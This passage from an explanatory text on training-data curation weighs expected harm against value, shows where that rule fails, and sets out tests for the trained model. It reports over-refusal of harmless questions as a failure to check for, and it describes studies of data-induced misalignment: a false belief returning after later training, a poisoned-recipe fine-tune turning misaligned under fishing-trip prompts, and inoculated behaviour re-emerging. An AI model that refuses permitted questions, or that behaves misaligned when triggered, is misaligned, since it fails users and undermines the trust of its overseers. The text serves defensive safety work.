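Rewriting the protocol as a general explanation might also save part of its value. If that lowered *V* to 0.4 and *p* to 0.02, the new text would narrowly pass, because its value of 0.38 would exceed its expected harm of 0.30. The sentence that states the myth needs to deny it, or, if the myth appears in a fine-tuning set, the answer needs to be corrected. Inoculation prompting is a fallback for sets whose errors the curator can't find or fix one by one.

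### Where the rule fails

People disagree about which values to use. If a curator sets *H* at 50 instead of 10, the health page's expected loss rises to 1.10 and the rule rejects the page. A parent worried about a suicidal teenager and a nurse who treats overdoses might choose very different numbers, and no measurement can show which is right.

The probabilities are also hard to obtain. A classifier's score measures how closely a page resembles the harmful examples it learned from, not the chance that training on the page will contribute to harm. If the classifier gives the health page a score of 0.5 and the curator uses that as *p*, the expected loss becomes 5.10. As the base-rate example showed, even a fairly accurate filter can be wrong about most of the pages it flags. The available correctness labels are no better for estimating *q*, because nobody has compared them with human judgments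 of accuracy.

The rule also treats each document separately, but models learn from documents together. Suppose five pages each describe one step of the dangerous protocol. Each page is nearly harmless alone, so the rule keeps all five, and the model can learn the whole protocol. A document's value also depends on the others, since the thousandth copy of a health leaflet adds much less than the first. A myth that many pages repeat in the same form does more damage than scattered errors. A curator could reduce these problems by grouping pages on the same subject and applying the rule to each group.

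### Checks on the trained model

Because the inputs are so uncertain, the curator should test whether the trained model behaves as the rule assumed. The tests depend on the text:

| Text and treatment | What to test |
|---|---|
| Health page, kept or rewritten | Accuracy and calibration on the subject, and refusals of harmless questions that use the same alarming words |
| Dual-use protocol, in a module or database | Questions without answer options, how much retraining restores the knowledge, and accuracy in neighboring subjects |
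| Myth, corrected or labeled | Belief in direct questions and in tasks that never mention the myth, and acceptance of true claims that sound doubtful |
| Flawed fine-tuning set, inoculated | Behavior with prompts that resemble the training data or the added instruction |

The developer should repeat these tests after every later stage of training. In one experiment, Mayne and colleagues trained a model on documents with warnings, along with extra examples that taught it to deny a false claim. When they removed the extra examples and continued training on the same documents, the model's belief in the claim quickly rose again, which a test at the end of the first stage would have missed.

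Testers also need prompts that resemble the flawed data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt described a user bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

Nobody can test every possible prompt, but *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to choose which ones to test. It compared the model's internal activity just before answering a prompt with its activity under the training instruction. The more similar the two were, the more of the suppressed behavior returned, and this similarity was a better predictor than similarity in wording. A tester could use it to rank thousands of candidate prompts and try the closest ones first.
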